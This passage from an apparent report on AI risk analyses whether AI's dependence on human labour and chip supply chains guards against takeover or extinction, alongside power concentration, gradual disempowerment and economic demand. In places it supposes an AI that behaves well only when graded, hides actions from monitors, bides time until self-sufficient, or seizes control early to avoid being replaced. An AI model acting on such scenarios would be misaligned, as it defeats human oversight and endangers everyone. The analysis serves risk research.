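Several barriers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03%. If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all of them, the total rises to about 5%. A model that behaved well whenever it expected to be graded could be such a cause. It would pass its evaluations, which would encourage operators to give it more access and regulators to approve it. It might then hide its actions from the people monitoring it.

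Behaving well in tests would not help an AI find people on remote islands, so this last protection is less likely to fail for the same reason as the others. It would work best against a sudden catastrophe that then ended, and worst against an AI that stayed in control and could maintain itself without human workers.

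## Does AI's need for human workers and supply chains protect us?

No AI system today could maintain itself without human workers. People generate the electricity that data centres run on, and they make, install and replace the chips. An AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity and spare parts and would soon stop working, so to keep running it would have to keep at least some people alive.

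This argument assumes that AI will still need people when it becomes able to kill them all, and that it will care about its own survival. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of recorded debates about AI risk, found one speaker who went further. The speaker argued that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI but leave some humans alive.

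Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, replied that both sides can lose a conflict. Graphics chips, which run most large AI models, last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Engineers carry much of the knowledge behind that supply chain in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, so an AI that killed them would probably destroy itself too.

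In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng puts even more weight on this unwritten knowledge and estimates that a superintelligence would depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years.

### From the mine to the data centre

An AI chip starts as very pure quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon and slice it into wafers, and chip factories print circuits on the wafers with light. The finished chips then go to data centres, which need cooling, network cables and a great deal of electricity. People still work at every stage:

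| Stage | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Run and repair machinery at sites scattered around the world |
| Wafers and chemicals | Purify silicon and supply hundreds of specialised chemicals |
| Chip-making machines | Assemble and calibrate equipment with parts from thousands of suppliers |
| Chip factories | Diagnose defects, adjust settings and fix machines, day and night |
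| Electricity | Deliver fuel, mend power lines and replace worn parts in power stations |
| Data centres | Install chips, repair cooling systems and connect cables |

The hardest stage to copy is probably making the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. They print with extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second with a laser, twice each. Each machine costs between $180 million and $380 million. According to dnhkng, ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology. A factory that uses the machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

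Owning the machines isn't enough either. TSMC and Samsung both buy them from ASML and have similar research budgets, but analysts estimate that more than 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025, against about half of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the difference to things TSMC's engineers have learned from millions of wafers and never written down, such as which machine runs slightly hot and how to compensate for it. Samsung was also using a newer transistor design, which may explain some of the gap, but the comparison still suggests that an AI with every manual and machine might make a lot of broken chips.

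The evidence that AI would depend on human workers for 10 to 20 years is weaker. When TSMC opened a factory in Arizona, it trained more than 600 American employees in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months, so people can pass on much of this knowledge in under two years if they cooperate. A rare earth processing plant takes seven to ten years to build outside China. The ultraviolet machines took even longer to develop, but an AI would inherit the existing ones. These delays might add up to a decade or more if they came one after another, but many could overlap.

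Supply chains can also survive losing a major supplier. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the neon that chipmakers used. Its two main producers shut down in March 2022 after Russia invaded. The industry avoided shortages by using stockpiles and recycling, though it relied on people to arrange this.

### How quickly would AI stop working?

Suppose that everyone died tomorrow and that chips failed at a constant rate, with a mean life of six years. The share still working after *t* years would be:

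share working = *e*^(−*t*/6)

About 43% of the chips would still work after five years and 19% after ten. At that rate, an AI that needed only a tenth of them could keep running for nearly 14 years. Real chips don't fail this evenly, since some wear out with age, but the example shows that a lack of new chips would weaken AI gradually.

A power failure would be much faster. Coal stations would run out of coal, nobody would repair power lines brought down by storms, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the power demand of large sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts, with rapid swings that already make it harder to keep the grid stable.

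Suppose, again for illustration, that data centres lost power at a constant rate, after two weeks on average. After 30 days, almost 99% of the chips would still work, but only about 12% would have electricity. Hydroelectric dams and solar panels might keep a few places running for longer.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways for services to fail together: they can share a weakness, or a failure in one can spread to the others. The sudden death of every worker would cause both kinds of failure. Power, water, transport and communications would all lose their staff on the same day, and each would then lose what the others supplied. In a less complete disaster, survivors could get by without a power grid, but a data centre couldn't.

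### When would AI no longer need people?

AI Impacts was explicitly describing something like today's society, so its argument no longer holds once AI can do all of this work itself. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a test for that point, counting an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

That is a demanding standard. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the AI systems would first have to repair and replace everything that wears out. To grow, they would then need to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build data centres and power plants. Eventually they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, and perhaps protect themselves from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

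The test also depends on what companies build. An AI might be clever enough to run power stations through robots, but if people were still running the stations when humanity died out, it could have too few robots in place to keep the grid running. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do such work and doing it. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

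In another essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the shift from human to machine labor into three stages. Today, if nobody could do any farm work, tractors would sit idle and harvests would fall to zero. Output in every other major industry would also fall to zero without people. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could just barely keep producing without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within several years. In her view, the production of AI, from mines to power plants, would follow, because better AI could learn physical skills from far less data.

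In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed sharply about how long it will take before AI can do without humans. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Lee is a journalist who has spent years covering self-driving cars and delivery robots.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
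| Within 20 years | – | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | – | 10–20% |

Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small robots delivered lunch along the pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. About ten years ago, Waymo's cars could handle 99% of situations, and nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

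Lee expects the same problem with human workers. For most jobs, a cheap machine bolted to the floor can do 95% or 99% of the work if a person brings it parts and repairs it. That person is hard to replace because the remaining work is varied and spread all over the world, such as climbing a telephone pole in one country and fixing a machine at a mine in another. A humanoid robot could in principle do both, but he thinks current ones have poor hands, short battery life and frequent breakdowns.

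Cotra suspects that software limits existing robots more than hardware does, in which case better AI would make them much more useful. She also thinks AI could learn the unwritten knowledge used in chip factories, either because companies train it on those tasks for profit or because it becomes good enough at trial and error to work them out. She doesn't assume that AI would need humanoid robots, either. A superintelligence might direct people in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that this might be possible, but thinks it could take decades.

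Cotra and Lee roughly agree about how fast robot production might grow, but they disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for that growth to have started. Cotra suggested that factories might now be making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. That fits Lee's estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

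The number of working robots also depends on how reliable they are. If each robot lasted only a week, Lee's example of a machine nobody would buy, fewer than 100,000 of those millions would be working at any one time in the tenth year.

They agreed more about what to watch. Both would track how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do. Lee also stressed the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair, and said that rapid growth even in mediocre ones would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count how many people it still needs. She guesses that it currently needs tens of millions. She thinks the risk of AI takeover depends heavily on whether that number falls to a million, or to a thousand.

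### What robots can do now

Robots improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's models had to pick up loose metal brackets, sort them and pack them into containers, and they succeeded 96% of the time.

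This proof of concept covered only one kind of task. If the 96% applies to each part and the errors are independent, a robot would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time, so someone would have to keep checking its work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google said automating this repetitive job could give technicians more time for complex building tasks, which fits Lee's view that robots and people will work side by side.

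General-purpose language models can now control robots as well, which matters for Cotra's theory that brains are the bottleneck. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart in every attempt. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models loaded five dishes in total over 90 attempts at the dishwasher task.

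Tests on real robots show similar progress. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra perform 16 tasks with a pair of robot arms, repeating each one 30 times. Its average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for OpenAI's best model two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 attempts.

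Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into an index. On this index, the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. But on the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. After another year at the recent pace, it would finish nine in ten, each taking about three minutes and costing $12. After a year at the slower two-year trend, it would finish about a quarter.

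Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and folding shirts is much simpler than maintaining a chip factory. Still, the robots' bodies hardly changed between September and November, so most of the improvement must have come from better AI, which supports one of Cotra's points. The results are much less informative about Lee's other concern, because none of the benchmarks tests whether a robot will still work after a year of use.

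### Could an AI get round the problem?

An AI that needed people could wait until it no longer did. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident of running its own supply chain without practising first, and that people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But the AI wouldn't have to practise in secret, because companies want AI to run chip factories and power stations and would be pleased to see it improve.

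Google and Mercedes-Benz are also among the backers of Apptronik, which makes the humanoids in the Mercedes trial and raised more than $1 billion in 14 months, according to Robozaps, a robotics website. Both companies therefore have a financial interest in the success they reported. They also have a commercial reason to make human work less necessary, as does every manufacturer that wants to lower its wage bill.

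Waiting is risky for an AI whose developers plan to replace it with a newer model, so it might gamble on an early takeover. But it would still have little reason to kill the people who keep its power on.

It is more plausible that an AI would plan at first to take control and keep the workers. Planned Obsolescence allows that AI systems might rule the world while people still did essential physical jobs for them. AI Impacts objects that the AI would have to persuade or coerce everyone with the relevant skills, who are scattered across the world. dnhkng adds that nobody can force an engineer to reveal an intuition, and that angry workers can sabotage a factory. Human rulers would face the same difficulty. But most of these people already do what an employer asks for a salary, and many might never find out that the orders came from an AI.

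Lee thinks AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Humanity would then have lost control without going extinct. But the arrangement might protect only a minority of people. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, they would make up around 1% of the world's population or less. It would also need the people who feed and care for them, but perhaps not most of the rest.

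Scavenging is riskier for the AI. There are many spare chips, solar panels, batteries and cars in the world, and chips in storage age much more slowly than chips in use. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average output over a year of the solar panels on ten houses. A small group of AI systems with a few robots might therefore keep running long after the grid failed, and build more robots from scrap. Each generation of robots would probably be less precise than the one that built it, so the process might fail before it produced a working chip factory. Much also depends on how much computing a very capable AI needs. Scavenging won't work if it needs thousands of servers for every few robots.

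An AI might also make chips more simply. Chipmakers use ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines because they print huge numbers of tiny circuits cheaply. An AI with no customers could draw each circuit with a beam of electrons, which is far slower but uses simpler equipment, or make the larger circuits of twenty years ago. So even if ASML's machines are hard to copy, an AI might not need them. But even simple chips require pure silicon, chemicals and a steady power supply, and no one has yet shown that robots can provide these without human workers.

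Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts points out that the usual reason for expecting AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals and wants resources to achieve them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to protect itself, but also less reason to attack. The remaining possibility is murder-suicide, which people do commit, and which an AI could carry out on behalf of a person who wanted everyone dead. Such an AI would be extremely dangerous, but it would have to kill everyone before its own power failed. The ability to keep operating after society collapses is one of the four things that RAND's researchers thought an AI would need. If its first attack left survivors in remote places, the AI would probably stop running before it could launch a second.

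### Protection or delay?

AI's dependence on people makes extinction considerably less likely in the next few years. Coxon reported a fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But even Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, said in January 2026 only that it might exist within five years. An AI that wanted to survive would have to be unusually quick or reckless to kill everyone before then.

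The effect on the long-run probability is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that in 20 of 100 possible futures, AI that would rather be rid of people takes control of the world. If self-sufficient AI turns out to be impossible in 15% of those futures, about the middle of Lee's range, then the AI's dependence on people permanently protects humanity in three of the 20. In the other 17, people survive only if they regain control before the AI stops needing them, or if the AI changes its mind.

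A delay would help much more if it came before a takeover. Researchers would have longer to learn how to align AI, and a failed attempt to seize power might frighten governments into acting while workers could still shut the machines down. But the delay may come after we lose control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thought extinction was still 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control could be only one to five. If he is right about the order, people would keep supplying power to an AI they could no longer stop during the years in between.

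## Could an order ruled by a few owners keep its own supply chains running?

Human rulers, like an AI that had taken over, would need people to keep their machines working. A medieval lord could live on what his own land produced, and a war two kingdoms away might never affect him. But someone who ruled through AI would need steady electricity, chips and machines from several countries, investors willing to keep paying, and enough public order to protect it all. If others could withhold any of these, corporate feudalism might not last long.

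### Who can cut off an owner?

Nobody owns the whole supply chain for AI chips. An AI company that tried to dictate terms to a country would still depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and a different government can give orders to each.

In November 2026 the United States used this kind of power against Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that had become a serious competitor. In July Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it said performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Fable (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). US rules limited sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for chips to rent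 in Europe.

Nine days later the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies getting round the limits in this way. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. The rule applies worldwide, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

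Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia that same week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

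So a state can seriously slow a company on another continent within days. It can also act against companies at home. The Straits Times reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before Kimi K3 appeared. Anthropic has since released a newer Fable.

This is strong evidence that no AI company is independent, but much weaker evidence that chokepoints protect the public. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying American companies, which can therefore build where their rivals can't. Moonshot's free models also hold down American companies' prices, so slowing Moonshot may strengthen the remaining owners.

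Other states also control chokepoints. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklist, and China announced controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side agreed to suspend its measure, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, so the American extension was in force for only six weeks.

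### Who would buy the output?

Unlike a medieval lord, who could eat what his peasants grew, a company needs customers. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Senator Sanders's office asks where demand will come from when most people can't afford what AI produces, and complains that the heads of AI companies have offered no answer.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas starts with a hypothetical island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The island then sells 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

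Imas also gives a numerical version, in which output depends on how much people spend:

output = fixed spending ÷ (1 − *m*)

Fixed spending doesn't depend on income, and *m* is the average share of each extra dollar that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. When workers receive 60% of income, *m* is 0.62, so fixed spending of 38 supports an output of 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, *m* falls to 0.235. Even if lower prices raise fixed spending to 40, output drops to about 52. To keep output at 100, fixed spending would have to double to about 77, and the extra money would have to come from someone other than workers.

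Investment could supply some of the demand that supply chains need. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Albrecht criticises a viral scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis by 2028. He points out that every dollar of output is income to someone. Owners save the income they don't spend, and their savings pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres.

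That is correct as accounting, but it doesn't guarantee that factories will run at full capacity. If owners want to save more than anyone wants to invest, output can fall until saving and investment match. In Imas's example, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at 100.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds that automation moves income from workers to capitalists, who spend less of it, and that this can cause a slump if policymakers do nothing. A central bank can turn the slump into an investment boom by keeping interest rates low enough. This may stop working if the rate the economy needs falls below zero, but employment subsidies would then help. Owners who wanted to avoid a slump would therefore still need a competent state.

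Imas doubts that the economy would shrink, because rich people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably step in first. The record so far supports him, since the American economy has kept growing while workers' share of income has fallen for decades.

American companies already depend heavily on richer customers. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, cites estimates that the top fifth of earners account for 47–65% of consumer spending. But many of these people are well-paid office workers, whose jobs Chen considers the most exposed to AI. To replace their spending, a few thousand owners would each have to spend vastly more than an office worker does.

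The owners might keep their supply chains running if they wanted things that have no natural limit, such as longer lives, colonies in space or more computing power than their rivals. A state could also be a very large customer. In 1944 the US government spent more than a third of national output on the war while it rationed meat and sugar. Machines could also create demand for other machines for a long time, since data centres need chips and chip factories need electricity. But someone would have to want this machinery to keep growing, either for what it produced or for the power it gave them.

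Competition makes the demand problem worse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies that know layoffs will reduce their sales but lay workers off anyway. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from other sources and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry then loses $35 in sales, but if ten equal companies share the loss, the company that replaced the worker loses only $3.50. In this example, the companies automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their owners.

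A monopolist would bear the whole $35 and so would automate less. A cartel of every company would also automate less, but a cartel that left some companies out would only reduce the problem. Finding buyers for the output is therefore harder under competitive capitalism than under corporate feudalism. A few owners acting together could keep enough people in paid work to protect their own sales. Competing companies would need a government to tax automation, the only policy that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think fully corrects the problem.

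Countries that import their AI might lose ownership as well as income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays about an eighth of its output to foreign owners of AI, who gradually acquire about 70% of its capital. Ordinary corporate taxes mostly miss these payments, but a tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on licence fees paid abroad, would capture them. These results depend on the model's assumptions. An importing country would have some leverage as long as the owners wanted its customers.

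### Investors and neighbours

Part of the money for automation comes from workers' savings, so if AI reduces wages too quickly, it can reduce the funding for further automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses "automation breakaway" to mean the point at which saving by the owners of capital and AI can pay for all further automation.

Suppose national income is 100, further automation costs 24 a year, and owners save 40% of their income. With half of all income, they save 20 and need another 4 from workers. With 60%, they save 24 and can cover the full cost themselves. In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation can bring breakaway closer even while it reduces total output, because it moves income towards the owners. A shrinking economy might therefore not prevent breakaway.

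The AI companies have not reached that point. Anthropic, for instance, was due to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors were already nervous. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chip companies did worse, with the main index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

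Falling share prices make it harder to raise money for new data centres, but existing ones can keep running. Lower prices may also help the richest owners buy out the others. Global Crossing, which built a worldwide fibre-optic network during the dot-com boom, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company then bought a majority stake for $250 million.

Public opposition was one reason investors were worried. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Residents had already been fighting these projects, often over electricity bills, water or noise. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.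 It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

Those are large sums, but a delayed project may still go ahead, and a company that loses in one county can try another or build in a country where residents have no say. The need for local consent limits owners mainly where people can vote, and corporate feudalism would take away the vote.

### Strikes and sabotage

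The people who run essential systems could refuse to work. Cotra guesses that AI's supply chain needs tens of millions of people, but a much smaller group could do great damage if it controlled something vital. In May 1974, power station workers in Northern Ireland joined a strike against the regional government, in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. They cut the electricity supply, and the British army didn't have the skills to run the stations. The government collapsed within two weeks.

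American air traffic controllers had less success in 1981. About 13,000 went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. Supervisors, nonstriking controllers and military controllers kept many planes flying. The controllers' work was also essential, but the government could find replacements. Owners would have the same advantage over power station workers if AI could run the stations.

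Sabotage takes fewer people. In December 2022, gunfire at two electrical substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for several days. But large data centres have guards and backup generators, so attacks on the grid might hurt the neighbours more than the owners. Saboteurs would have to keep causing damage faster than the owners could repair it, while avoiding AI surveillance.

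A revolt also requires people with leverage to use it for everyone else's benefit. Owners could offer high pay and good medical care to the few thousand engineers they needed, much as lords gave land to their knights. The engineers might then defend the order. Winning over tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries this way would be harder, so owners are much more vulnerable to strikes today than they would be after further automation.

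### What happens as automation spreads?

Most of these checks would weaken as machines took over more of the work. Owners would need fewer workers, and they would no longer need outside investors once they could buy new machines with their own savings. But they would still depend on one another, because automating one factory doesn't give its owner control of the others in the supply chain.

That dependence could hold a cartel together. Suppose each member earns 10 a year. One of them could make 30 in one year by undercutting the rest, but they would then stop supplying it with chips, and it would earn only 2 in each later year. Over ten years, the rebel would make 48 and a loyal member 100. The threat of a cutoff works only as long as the rebel can't find another supplier, and carrying it out gives every potential victim a reason to build one. China now has such a reason, though copying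 TSMC and ASML could take it many years.

| | Stable order | Unstable order | Order split between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips and machines** | Owners depend on one another and punish anyone who breaks ranks | An outside government can cut off the owners | Each bloc has its own supply chain |
| **Buyers** | Owners and states buy enough, or pay others to consume | Owners save more than they can invest | Each bloc's government buys much of the output |
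| **Finance** | Owners' savings pay for new machines | Owners need outside investors | Each government funds its own companies |
| **Workers** | Owners need few people and can replace or reward them | Many workers can stop essential systems | Each bloc keeps its own essential workers loyal |

Today's AI companies mostly fit the middle column, so an attempt to establish corporate feudalism now would probably fail. Corporate feudalism would have a better chance if it developed gradually, with elected governments still keeping the peace and supporting demand. Meanwhile, the owners would become less dependent on everyone else, so strikes might no longer be effective by the time people wanted to strike.

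The conflict over chips suggests that rival American and Chinese blocs are more likely than a single worldwide cartel. Competition between lords sometimes helped medieval peasants. In many places, a serf who escaped to a town and lived there for a year and a day became free, partly because towns needed workers. A bloc that ran on AI would not have that reason to take in people from its rival.

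## Could rule by a few owners itself end in extinction?

Corporate feudalism could lead to human extinction, so the two outcomes are not mutually exclusive. Owners who no longer needed other people's work would have less reason to keep those people alive. But the owners are human too, so humanity would become extinct only if they also died. Anyone who expects feudalism to end in extinction therefore has to explain how the owners would lose control of their AI, destroy one another or make a fatal mistake.

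### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how everyone could lose control without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because none of them could work without people.

Companies have needed workers, so they have paid wages, which people spend on the things they want. AI could take over the work and then the decisions, such as what to invest in and which suppliers to use. A company that made every decision wait for a human would lose business to faster competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that the change could begin earlier, with people who work alongside AI assistants. If they mostly follow the assistant's judgment and outcompete people who work without AI, their work may stop reflecting human values.

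States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and "The Intelligence Curse" explains why a government that no longer needed them might neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could draft laws and run agencies until the officials nominally in charge no longer understood the system well enough to change it.

Cultures have depended on people to create and spread ideas, so ideas that harmed their believers tended to spread less. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have now almost disappeared. AI could keep producing and spreading an idea no matter how much it harmed its believers.

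A loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, while AI-made news and entertainment can make people more comfortable with letting AI make decisions. Both let companies automate faster. In the past, people could often use one kind of influence to make up for the lack of another, as when nineteenth-century governments limited child labour in factories. This would be harder if people had lost influence in every area.

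At first, people might live well even as they controlled a shrinking share of the economy. Extinction would require them to lose the means of survival too, such as food. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre a year, and solar developers often pay several times as much. If AI companies wanted enough land for power and data centres, they could outbid farmers until people without wages couldn't afford food, even if nobody wanted them to starve. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi goes further and expects that people will compete to hand control to AI until, fairly soon, no humans are left.

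This last step is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI doesn't make the loss permanent if people can still replace the AI or take the decisions back. People have also survived losing a ruler's protection. Scottish Highland chiefs kept many tenants on their land partly because the tenants fought for them. After the British government broke the clans' military power in 1746, landlords had more use for rent than for soldiers, and many evicted their tenants to make room for sheep. Most of those tenants moved to the coast, the cities or overseas. People under a worldwide feudal order might have nowhere to go, but extinction would require the owners to die too, whereas the Highland landlords kept their estates.

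Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that the owners would lose power. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he points out that if nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could also ask AI whether they were heading for disaster, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate if AI is aligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

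Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, whose products flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. People gradually accept that AI systems may pursue goals of their own, and the few who object lose influence. More than 99% of resources could eventually go toward those goals without any AI having tried to seize power. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely. He finds it even harder to believe that people would not notice and try to stop it if it was going to kill them.

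Kulveit replied that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over the money. This is a good example of a ruler keeping his title without his power, but people noticed the loss as it happened. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and drove out another.

### Would today's owners stay in charge?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a more specific reason to think that owners could lose control. Landowning aristocrats had most of the capital and a firm hold on politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but industrialists overtook them within 100 to 200 years. Factories could earn far more than farmland, and many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little of the aristocrats' money. Landlords also understood harvests better than factories, so they struggled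 to set rents that captured most of a factory's value.

Millidge expects independent AI systems to overtake human owners in a similar way. If an AI kept even a little of the value it created, it could invest that and grow. Suppose that human owners start with the whole economy, which doubles in size in each round of growth, and that they keep a fixed part of their share each time. After ten rounds, they would have:

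| Part of their share kept in each round | Share of the economy | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 926 times |
| 90% | 35% | 357 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | The same |

Millidge thinks that established owners have usually received less than half of the value from new growth. But in the first two rows the owners become vastly richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks, and in the last row they are no poorer. Millidge accepts that people might live better than today for decades or even centuries. In the long run, their survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and whether those systems sought the same resources as people.

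The comparison also depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn. Industrialists could own factories, but an AI company's profits normally belong to its human shareholders. Davidson doesn't see why competition would change that, because a person could let an AI trade without supervision and still keep the proceeds. Today's owners might then lose out to other people with better AI, but corporate feudalism would continue under the new owners.

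The law could change, though. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company for AI agents, called the A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, which is a reasonable answer as long as people can vote.

### Owners who let people die

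In Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011), the writer Peter Frase imagines what might follow capitalism once machines do most of the work. The result depends on whether resources are plentiful and whether people share power:

| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism | Socialism |
| **Hierarchy** | Rentism | Exterminism |

Under rentism, owners of patents and licences charge people for things that machines could copy at almost no cost. This is close to corporate feudalism. If there isn't enough for everyone to live like the rich, Frase fears exterminism, a term he takes from the historian E. P. Thompson.

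Frase argues that workers and owners have always needed each other, even when they fought. Without that need, owners would see a large, poor population mainly as a threat. They could buy people off with welfare, but people might then demand more. Owners who retreated to guarded enclaves would still fear the people outside, and some owners might eventually decide to kill them.

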